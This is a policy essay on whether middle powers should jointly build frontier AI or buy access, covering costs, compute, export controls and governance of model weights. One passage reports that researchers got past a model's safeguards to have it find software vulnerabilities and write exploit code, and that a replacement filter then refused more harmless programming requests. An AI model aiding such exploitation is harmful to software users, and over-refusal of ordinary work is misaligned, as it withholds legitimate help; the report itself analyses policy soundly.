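Some European AI researchers object to the comparison for another reason. Rüland interviewed critics, including members of a rival network called ELLIS, who said that AI research doesn't need one central machine the way particle physics does. ELLIS had wanted a network of institutes modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, though Rüland points out that the laboratory's founders had promoted it as a sort of CERN for biology. The critics are right that thousands of researchers can run small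 experiments in different places. But Juijn and colleagues are right that training a large model is better done centrally, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work much less efficiently when they are far apart. Their proposal would allow at most five computing sites and put nearly all the researchers in one city.

### Open research and closed models

Proponents mainly propose to deal with dangerous results by publishing some research and protecting the rest. Petropoulos and colleagues would release models in three ways, depending on the danger. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models so that small companies could build on them. Once a model became too dangerous to publish, for example because it could help somebody make a biological weapon, the laboratory would license the weights to approved companies, which would pay towards the research. It would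 keep the weights of the most dangerous models and offer only hosted access. Full members could take part in the most sensitive research, while partial members and outside universities would work on the rest.

This would work well while most of the laboratory's models were safe to publish. But as its models improved, more of them would be too dangerous to release, so a successful laboratory would gradually publish less. It would also have a financial reason to withhold models sooner than safety required, because it could charge for models it licensed but not for those it gave away. Independent experts would advise on each release, but governments would make the final decision, and they would have to make up any income lost by publishing.

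Brundage would start with the closed part. He wants to keep the weights secret but open the project to scrutiny, with strong protection for whistleblowers and public knowledge of who can change the models' behaviour. He would also test whether the project could divide its technical secrets among groups of staff, so that no one who left could take them all. He concedes that dividing them too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. That division would also be very unlike CERN, where visitors are supposed to take home what they learn.

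Even when research is safe to publish, publishing it can conflict with a laboratory's industrial aims. EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) presents the open-science culture of Europe's shared laboratories as an advantage for a future AI research council, and for safety research it is. If European scientists discovered how to make models reliable, the world would benefit from every developer copying them. But the companies with the most chips, which are American, would be best placed to use the discovery. A government that had joined to improve safety could welcome that result, but one that had paid for a European competitor would have helped the companies it wanted to compete with.

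## Buying access and regulating companies instead of building

Many people who worry about dependence on American AI still think middle powers should leave frontier models to the companies that already build them. Some want governments to negotiate for access and spend their money on using AI well. Others care most about safety and want governments to regulate developers, which does not require owning one.

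Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, belongs to the first group. He worked out what a joint frontier project would take, but he would rather see middle powers buy American AI and make themselves useful to the country that sells it. His position holds up if at least one of three claims is true:

1. American companies will go on selling their best models abroad.
2. A model some months behind the best is good enough.
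3. Middle powers have enough to bargain with to keep the supply open.

If the first claim is true, members don't have the problem a consortium is meant to solve. If it is false but the second is true, they can still get by with older or open models. If both are false, they have to rely on bargaining. Leicht accepts that if bargaining fails too, a country that wants to be safe needs its own frontier model. The case against joint development therefore needs only one of the three arguments to hold.

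### What the buyers would do instead

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that they cannot compete in building it, because the most ambitious plans outside the United States and China aim for the computing capacity that American companies had a year ago.

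Leicht thinks a half-successful national project is the most dangerous outcome, because it fails slowly. A government that has put a few hundred million euros into its own model will keep hearing that things are going well, and will put off negotiating for anything better. It will also be tempted to make ministries and companies use the model. Leicht says French civil servants already start every meeting by spending five minutes trying to log in to an inferior substitute for Zoom, and then phone each other. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he argues that companies stuck with worse AI will lose customers abroad, the government will protect them as well, and the protection will spread until removing it would be too painful.

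This is an argument against protecting a consortium's product from competition, and a consortium could in principle do without such protection. But Leicht's own plan for a joint project includes some protection because he doubts the project could win enough customers otherwise.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), by Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues at the London think tank Chatham House, describes four courses for a middle power. It can specialise in one or two parts of the supply chain until it becomes indispensable, as the Netherlands has with ASML. It can align with one superpower in return for favourable terms, as the United Arab Emirates did by investing in American data centre projects. It can share costs and bargaining power with similar countries. Or it can hedge, as Japan does, by combining foreign suppliers with a few capabilities of its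 own.

Chatham House recommends "informed dependence" to countries that align. It advises them to get the terms in writing, employ people who can evaluate foreign systems, and plan how to leave. It also lists an Airbus-style model of joint development among the things countries might share, but it doesn't expect the European Union to lead at the frontier.

Brookings also only partly opposes joint development. Under its "modular sovereignty" proposal, middle powers would pool whatever needs scale, including some large training runs, but would not compete to build the best general-purpose model. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may refuse a Chinese supplier at any price. Governments would create the market by committing part of their ordinary purchasing to it. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year,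 while public funding for the EU's planned AI gigafactories is at most €10 billion.

Brookings expects this course to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, about as much as Leicht's frontier project, though some of the money would come from existing government spending. It would also remain subject to American control. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI venture that Brookings presents as a starting point, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

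### The cut-off of June 2026

The claim that supply will stay open was tested hardest in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security holes. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

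Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it. The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company repeated the exercise and found that weaker models, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, foreign attackers could already download a model with the capabilities that prompted the order.

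| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Customers worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Customers worldwide | Access restored after the controls ended |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. He confirmed the decision on X, writing that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Foreign customers therefore regained access to a slightly different product, on terms that Anthropic and the US government had settled without them.

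At the G7 summit in Évian, allied leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that would get round the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). The first organisations to regain access, on 26 June, were American.

The legal reasoning may outlast the episode. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised three times since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. If courts accept the department's new reading, Washington can require a licence for any foreigner's use of any American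 model it considers dangerous enough.

The episode showed that the US government could switch off a leading model worldwide within hours, and that allies had no part in the decision. But Americans lost access too, so it was not a case of the US denying foreigners a model that Americans could use. Leicht called Fable a "red herring" for this reason in an interview that Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours on 19 June, saying that British companies had no less access to it than American ones.

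He was right about Fable, but a week later approved American organisations regained access to Mythos, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners. An earlier gap had lasted longer. Leicht reports in the *Periphery* essay that Anthropic's first list of Mythos users, in April, contained no foreign company or government, and that Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend it. By late May a handful of American firms had used the most capable model for two months while everyone else waited. Those two months are better evidence for fears of unequal access than the 18 days in June.

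### What a buyer can bargain with

Leicht describes three risks of relying on a foreign supplier, each needing a different defence. The supplier might raise prices or quietly supply a weaker model, which a country can guard against by making sure its software works with several companies' models. It might ration computing capacity when chips are short. Nobody can stockpile AI, so a country would need suppliers with data centres in several places. Finally, the supplier or its government might cut the country off. Leicht thinks no importer can remove that risk completely, but he would run the most sensitive government systems in secure domestic data centres and keep a second-best developer such as Mistral in business as a joint fallback for European allies.

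Leicht's main proposal is to trade computing capacity for access to AI models. American companies are short of sites and electricity, so a country would offer land, power and fast permits for a data centre, and the company would promise to offer for sale in that country any model it sold in the United States. Leicht thinks a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be a strong offer. If the US government later restricted exports, the company would have a reason to lobby for an exception, since it would otherwise break its contract and might lose the data centre.

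Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which can bring unrelated grievances into a deal. In talks on the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, American negotiators brought up food safety standards in December 2025. OpenAI later backed away from its British data centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices, which somewhat weakens his advice because it shows that companies can pull back too. Leicht said in June that he knew of no existing deal with the guarantee he has in mind.

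Such a guarantee would not have helped a customer on 12 June, because a contract cannot override an export order and Anthropic was not favouring any market over another. Leicht designed it for cases where Washington has to choose whom to supply and does not regard the model as very dangerous, and it would be more useful then. For the most sensitive models, he thinks allies would also have to meet American security standards and accept questions about their ties to China. Reed mentioned a report in *Wired* that Anthropic's decision to give the South Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos had helped provoke the June order.

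Middle powers could bargain harder by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or memory chips. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to *The Moonshot*, suggests that they pool this leverage to negotiate for frontier access before trying to build a model. If the coalition fell apart, its members would have learned that it couldn't hold together after spending much less than $500 billion. If it held together but Washington refused access, they would already have the alliance they needed for a joint project.

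Brookings opposes using the supply chain as a weapon, because it would invite the confrontation that middle powers should avoid. Washington may object to a bargaining bloc, even one that makes no threats. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar members of Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, from also joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. But the wording is broad enough to cover a group of allies, so a coalition formed to buy AI could face much of the same American pressure as one formed to build it.

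### How far behind is too far?

One argument against building a frontier model is that most users don't need the best one. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a near-frontier model is enough for manufacturing, health care and shipping. Brookings adds that near-frontier Chinese open models cost very little to obtain, which weakens the commercial case for building another.

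Leicht disagrees about the uses that matter most to a state. In cyber defence or financial trading, a model is good enough only if it keeps up with a rival's model. Both claims can be true, because near-frontier models may cover nearly all of a country's AI use while the remainder includes the defence of its banks and power stations. Even there, a small lag doesn't always matter. If Anthropic's tests are right, the ability that alarmed Washington in June was already common among older models.

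Open models seem to be getting harder to obtain. Leicht sees Chinese companies retreating from open release. The investor Tunguz reports that in August the Chinese developer Z.ai published a smaller model under a permissive licence but made access to its flagship subject to a review that depends on the hosting company's revenue.

A state that doesn't want to depend on Chinese releases could pay for a fast follower of its own, and could also train that follower's model further on confidential data. Leicht doubts second place in general, and he also objects that the term covers two different businesses. One does all its own research but is slower, so it spends nearly as much as a leader and never has the best product to sell. The other saves money by copying the leaders, so it would be stopped by a lockout, which is the situation the state had funded it for.

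Reed suggested telling Washington that the project, by publishing its models, would offer a Western alternative to Chinese open models. Leicht doubted this would work, because a follower that reliably published everything four months late would limit how long any American security advantage, or any American company's period of exclusive sales, could last.

For short interruptions, though, a follower's model or an open one may be enough. Suppose something like June happened every year, with the best model unavailable for 19 days, and a fallback model was worth 90% as much as the best one. The loss would be

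0.1 × 19/365 ≈ 0.5%

of whatever frontier AI was worth to the country in a year. Leicht's joint project would cost about $125 billion a year, so as insurance against such interruptions alone it would break even only if frontier AI were worth about $24 trillion a year to its members, which is roughly the output of the whole European Union. The 90% is a guess, but the conclusion survives a much worse fallback. Proponents of a consortium need to argue from long exclusions, or from the power that the threat of one would give Washington. June's interruption is too small to justify the expense.

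### Regulating developers that others own

None of these ways of securing supply makes the models safer. For people whose main worry is dangerous AI, the obvious alternative to a consortium is to regulate the companies. Owning one developer gives a government no authority over the others, and it gives the government a reason to regulate its own more leniently.

Anthropic itself wants a version of this. While objecting to the June order, it said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts, and it later called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A company naturally prefers regulation to losing its business to a public monopoly, but the order does illustrate Anthropic's complaint. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and no agreed standard existed for how serious a flaw had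 to be before a government stepped in. Anthropic has since started drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how much ability the method unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

Middle powers can have some influence over safety without owning anything. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and Chatham House counts the ability to shape standards and govern access as a form of national power. But the British testers had no say in the shutdown, and when Anthropic later promised early access to future models, it promised it to the US government.

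A country that imports its AI can use regulation to keep a model out of its market, but not to make a foreign company supply one or to slow the company's work in its own laboratories. Strict rules may even give the company a reason to sell elsewhere first. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how American technology companies behave, yet concludes that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". A government worried about both safety and supply would therefore need more than regulation, but an access deal and a fallback model could meet that need instead of a share in a consortium.

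### When to stop buying and start building

Leicht told Reed he would change his mind and support a joint frontier project if enough governments were willing to pay and the US government either blocked deals that trade computing capacity for access or stopped sending chips even to allied data centres. He admitted that events were moving faster than he had expected. He had thought countries would have at least another year to arrange access deals before Washington seriously considered export controls on models.

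Leicht guesses that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost of a joint project, because chips become harder to buy, the leaders pull further ahead and Washington becomes more alert to the threat. A government that keeps buying access until its supplier lets it down may no longer be able to afford to build. It could reduce that risk a little by insisting on owning some of the chips in the data centres it hosts. Those chips would run a fallback model in the meantime and be useful to a consortium later.

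## Whether a consortium could afford and reach the frontier

Proposals for joint AI development carry price tags from $150,000 to $1 trillion, mainly because they price different things.

| Proposal | What the price covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Computing for a first product based on open models | $150,000 |
| Abecassis and colleagues | One leading training run in 2028 | $6.6 billion |
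| Abecassis and colleagues | One leading cluster of chips in 2028 | $20.6 billion |
| Juijn and colleagues | A public laboratory for three years | €31.5 billion |
| CAIRNE and euRobotics | A research programme for six years | €100 billion |
| Leicht | A frontier AI company for four years | About $500 billion |
| MacAskill | One leading training run around 2030 | $1 trillion |

### One training run or a whole programme

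Abecassis and colleagues extrapolated from two projects of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Training its model Grok 4 cost about $480 million, including electricity and a share of the hardware but not salaries. The hardware behind the earlier Grok 3 cost $3 billion. They took these as the leading costs of 2025 and assumed that past growth would continue, at 2.4 times a year for runs and 1.9 times for clusters. For 2028 this gives

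$480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion for the run, and

$3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion for the cluster.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the cost of a run only doubled each year, it would reach $3.8 billion in 2028, and if it tripled, $13 billion. Abecassis and colleagues repeat a warning from the research group Epoch AI, which supplied much of their data, that such figures have "significant limitations". They also list higher forecasts, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026. Their own trend gives $1.15 billion for that year and about $38 billion for 2030. MacAskill's trillion-dollar figure is closer to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast for the cost of an entire cluster in 2030.

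A developer needs much more than one run and one cluster. Leicht tried to price everything a new frontier company would need in its first four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation for voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | About $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing capacity at the start | $25 billion |
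| Electricity, grid improvements and power stations | $13 billion |
| Renting AI agents from foreign companies | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

The first item would buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts. Leicht guesses that this matches what one major American laboratory has already scheduled. The cost works out at nearly $100,000 a chip, more than the big American companies pay, because the project would be inexperienced and would have to buy in a crowded market. The $25 billion rental budget would cover only 20 months of a cluster similar to xAI's Colossus, for which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month.

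Some of the smaller figures look wrong. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his proposed pay of $5–8 million a year each, they would cost $3–4.8 billion over four years. His $3 billion for electricity is probably too low, since drawing 5.5 gigawatts continuously at $60 a megawatt-hour costs about $2.9 billion a year. These corrections partly cancel out and would hardly change the total. The chip figure matters far more, and Leicht, who says he is no semiconductor expert, warns that it could be far off.

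The $80 billion for compensation is unusual. It would fund lower electricity bills, payments to towns near data centres and "AI dividends" for people the project harmed. Leicht calls it effectively a package of bribes, though governments might spend some of the money anyway. Without the compensation, the project would cost a little over $400 billion.

Leicht's chips and data centres alone cost 13 to 15 times as much as the cluster in the *Blueprint*. But his price includes the buildings, and the computers would have to handle years of experiments, several generations of models and the AI agents that write the company's code. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that leading laboratories may pay for several runs and clusters a year, and they expect the necessary infrastructure to cost tens of billions. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of about ten, and the disagreement is over whether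 a consortium can succeed with much less computing than its competitors.

### Money and time

Leicht's project would cost about $125 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of the combined output of the European Union, Canada and Australia. Rich countries can afford that, but it would be a significant expense, given that the EU's entire budget is only about 1% of its members' income.

American spending is much larger. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the biggest US technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion. As of October, four of those companies planned to spend as much as $740 billion on all their capital projects. Leicht's annual budget is about a sixth of that $740 billion.

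The comparison overstates the difficulty of the consortium's task. The American companies need most of their data centres to serve customers, while a new developer would have few customers at first. Epoch AI also finds that organisations other than the top frontier laboratories use a lot of the world's AI compute. A consortium would have to match one laboratory, not the whole industry. However, customers help pay for the American companies' next data centres, whereas a consortium would have to ask its member governments for more money.

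A consortium may find it harder to build quickly than to raise the money. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that opening quickly matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, more than doubling its electricity price would. If the loss scaled with capacity, a year's delay to Leicht's 5–6 gigawatt project would cost $25–30 billion.

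Germany came last in the ranking because its projects take longest, while Finland and Canada did well. A consortium that wanted to build quickly would therefore build in Finland and Canada, with much of the money coming from Germany. Leicht expects some treasuries to insist on investment at home, and would add sites for political reasons. That might keep the coalition together, but each slow site would delay part of the computing capacity.

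### What the members already have

According to the *Blueprint*, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. The American and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's count of chip clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has since estimated, from customs records and Chinese production, that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share seems to be growing. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026.

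China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may come from the change in method. The *Blueprint* counts about 1.4 million "H100 equivalents", each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, in the United States, China and the rest of the G7. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the older count missed most of the chips. Europe's position looks much the same as before, with about 5% of the world's AI data centre capacity according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026).

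Even 5% overstates what a consortium could use, because the chips are scattered and belong to others. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, one of Leicht's three founding members, has no publicly known major site in operation.

Abecassis and colleagues point to planned European capacity, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together the gigafactories would hold about half a million chips, a sixth of the number Leicht wants. Researchers and companies across Europe would also expect to use them.

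The computing power needed to reach the frontier also keeps growing. A Blackwell chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, so Leicht's 3 million would equal 7.5 million H100s, or 44% of Stanford HAI's world total. But world capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. Even if it only doubled each year from now on, the same chips would be less than 3% of the total after four years. They might still be enough for one laboratory, but Leicht accepts that American laboratories will probably add to the capacity they have scheduled.

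A group of European economists and policymakers, including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, wants Europe to have 15% of world capacity by 2030. If the world total doubled every year until then, Europe would need 48 times its current capacity to reach that share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's share will still be around 5% in 2031.

### Better methods and the leaders' head start

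A consortium with fewer chips could still catch up if good methods matter more than scale. The best evidence that they do comes from Anthropic's Kaplan, who writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in AI ability and that most of the company's 2026 models were trained using fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, an eighth of what the *Blueprint* projects for the leading run of 2026.

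Almost any rich country could pay that. But it covers only the use of a method that Anthropic first had to find by running many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A consortium couldn't simply license the resulting methods because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, frontier developers keep them as trade secrets rather than patenting them.

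Better data may be easier to get. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This supports the *Blueprint*'s proposal that members share the cost of cleaning data and paying experts to label it. A consortium could also start with the public datasets, as could any other developer.

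The largest models in that experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10²⁶, and results at one scale may not hold at the other. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little or even do harm in small runs but help a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory that could afford only small tests might discard it. This is a problem for the *Blueprint*'s plan to run many small experiments and a few large ones, since the small experiments would have to show which ideas deserve a large run.

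The leaders also have better AI agents to do the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

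Suppose a consortium started level with the leader but improved at the old pace, while the leader improved *r* times as fast. After *T* years the consortium would be

*T*(1 − 1/*r*)

years behind. Over two years, METR's central estimate of 2 produces a lag of a year. The lowest estimate produces a lag of about two months, the highest about 16 months, and the figure of 1.4 about seven months.

A real consortium would start behind the leading companies, but it could rent AI agents from them and learn from what they publish. Leicht budgets $3 billion for foreign agents over the first 18 months. He worries that American companies may refuse to sell them to a competitor, and reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier AI. The consortium could get round this by running the foreign agents in its own data centres and giving the American company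 income it would not want to lose.

OpenAI's records suggest that the leaders may be pulling away even faster. The company measured how well 13 of its models, before their final stages of training, predicted unseen computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not mean that the models became useful seven times faster, but it makes the frontier look less likely to slow down while governments negotiate.

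Kaplan's evidence therefore helps a consortium less than it first seems to. The final run may cost much less than the *Blueprint* projected, but working out what to run takes skilled researchers, large experiments and strong AI agents, and the leading developers have more of all three.

### Training one model in several countries

During ordinary pre-training, thousands of chips process different pieces of text at the same time. Each group of chips calculates how the weights should change, and all the groups combine their results before the next step. A step may take only seconds, so the chips need very fast connections.

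Distant sites can reduce the traffic by training separately for many steps and then merging their weights, as the participants in Project Tapestry did. If a step takes *s* seconds, a merge takes *m* seconds and the sites merge every *k* steps, the share of time the chips spend waiting is

*m* / (*m* + *ks*).

A full copy of a model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, is two terabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites merge their copies after every step, the chips are idle 94% of the time. Merging every 100 steps cuts the idle time to 14%, and merging every 500 steps cuts it to 3%. Faster connections or compressed files would reduce it more.

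But infrequent merging can make the model worse, as it did in Tapestry's small experiment, because the sites' copies of the model diverge between merges. Low idle time can therefore be misleading, since the chips may be busy while the model learns less. The experiment was too small to predict how much worse a frontier model would be.

Abecassis and colleagues cite a collaboration between GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol as proof that countries can already pool computing. The partners use federated learning, in which each centre keeps its own data and machines, as in Tapestry. This helps hospitals that aren't allowed to send patient records abroad, but it doesn't make distant computers as efficient as a single cluster. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated computing will keep some advantage.

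Other kinds of work are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts problems and the developer rewards good answers. Different sites can generate the attempts and send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with the model's weights. They can also run separate experiments, test finished models and serve local users. A consortium could therefore pre-train in one or two large data centres and use the members' other chips for this work, although each site running the model would need a copy of the weights.

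### Chips, lithography machines and memory

All these plans depend on American chip designers. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC manufactures almost all the leading chips. China is not a real alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Replacing the American designs and Taiwanese factories would be another enormous project. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the American effort to bring chipmaking back to the United States at more than $500 billion over 20 years, about as much as Leicht's entire plan.

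Washington could easily impose a chip embargo, because it already has the legal powers and most of the chips come from American companies. Leicht points out that the US government could even treat its allies worse than China. It allows some sales to China partly to discourage Chinese companies from making their own chips, and it has less reason to worry that European companies will do the same. The consortium's strongest supporter in Washington might be Nvidia, which wants customers besides a few large American companies.

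Leicht would back this up with a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped the consortium from buying chips, its members would withhold supplies that American AI companies need, including raw materials, memory chips and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, made only by ASML, that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. The members would ask only that Nvidia be allowed to keep selling to them. American officials who expected the project to fail might well allow the sales rather than face a supply crisis.

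Memory might be the strongest part of the threat. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, which shows how much a chip designer depends on it. But much of the world's advanced memory comes from South Korea, which is not among Leicht's founding members, so the founders would have to rely mainly on ASML at first.

An ASML embargo would be awkward to use. TSMC needs the machines to make chips for the consortium as well as for the Americans, so a ban on sales to TSMC would hurt both sides. A ban on sales to factories in the United States would spare TSMC's Taiwanese plants but leave most of Nvidia's supply untouched. Machines already in use would keep working, at least while ASML serviced them. ASML makes the machines' light sources in California, so the US government could retaliate by blocking their export.

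Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that hosting a company's headquarters or factories doesn't by itself give a government control. The Dutch government can refuse export licences, but it would be asking ASML, a private company, to give up large sales for the benefit of the whole coalition. Zafar (2026), in *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*, reports that the United States buys 80% of advanced chips, so American demand ultimately pays for many of ASML's machines. The other members would probably have to compensate the Netherlands, and Leicht's budget doesn't provide for this.

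A better defence might be to buy chips early. A consortium that received them before the US government felt threatened could keep training for several years. This is another reason to move quickly, and a reason not to announce at the outset that the aim is to overtake the United States.

### How members might share the bill

The members could borrow a funding model from CERN, Intelsat or Airbus, or they could contribute buildings, power and people instead of cash.

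| Funding model | How it works | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income-scaled dues | Members pay in proportion to national income | Large countries pay most, whatever they use |
| Equity | Members buy shares and own part of the developer | The shares may become worthless |
| Launch aid | Governments lend money and recover it from sales | Models become obsolete before they repay the loan |
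| Contributions in kind | Members supply computing, data, sites or staff | Members must agree what each contribution is worth |

Dues are simple and predictable, and they suit research that nobody expects to sell, but they would be painful at Leicht's scale. Germany has about a fifth of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, so it would owe about $25 billion a year, compared with the roughly $300 million it pays to CERN. In return, it would probably demand more than an equal vote.

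Equity gives taxpayers a share of any success, which is one reason Leicht prefers it. But if the project had a one-in-four chance of success and would otherwise be worthless, it would have to be worth $2 trillion if it succeeded for its owners to break even on average. A government might reasonably invest on worse terms for the sake of its security, but it should then count the difference as defence spending.

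Launch aid fits specialised products better than frontier models. For example, a government could lend a company money to adapt the shared model for hospitals and recover the loan from sales over several years, while the consortium replaced the underlying model.

Contributions in kind are easier for governments to defend to voters because the money can be spent at home. But if members received rights in proportion to what they supplied, they would have to price each contribution, and its value can change quickly. A data centre that opens two years late is worth much less than its owner spent on it. The fairest method would be to credit computing only when a member delivers it, at that day's rental price.

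Secret training methods are harder to value. The other members can't judge what a secret is worth until they have seen it, and its owner can't take it back afterward. Abecassis and colleagues want the founding agreement to protect secrets that members bring with them and to set rules for sharing those they develop together. A company such as Mistral might still hold back its best ideas unless the consortium bought the company outright, as Leicht proposes.

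Most of the budget would have to be cash, because Nvidia and top researchers are unlikely to accept anything else. Members could buy equity to pay for chips and salaries, and contribute land, electricity and data in kind. That would let a smaller country with spare power, such as Finland, earn a larger share than its income alone would buy.

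## Who would hold the weights

If Finland supplied a consortium's main data centre and Germany paid for most of the chips in it, Finnish police would guard the building and a Finnish utility would power it. Germany would own a large share of the model weights but could not use them without Finland's cooperation. The proposals deal with this problem in very different ways.

| Design | Where the weights sit | What protects members from the host |
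|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One isolated site in a neutral country | The host's neutrality and an international staff |
| Intelsat for AGI | Data centres in several founding countries, with half the computing in the United States | Encryption that six of nine founders must agree to remove, and kill switches |
| The *Blueprint* | A few core facilities, fewer than there are members | For the founders to decide |
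| Open publication | Anywhere | Everyone can have a copy |

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a host for MAGIC because it has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would face prison for leaking secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Reviewers would check results before sharing them even with researchers from member countries. The paper also says that researchers could work remotely instead of moving to the site, but it is hard to see how they could do so on computers with no outside connection.

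A neutral host such as Singapore has less reason to steal the model than a great power does. But Singapore would be the only country with advanced AI on its territory, and a larger country could blockade or threaten it. A treaty could forbid the host's police to enter the site, as diplomatic law does for embassies, but it would restrain the host only if its government chose to comply.

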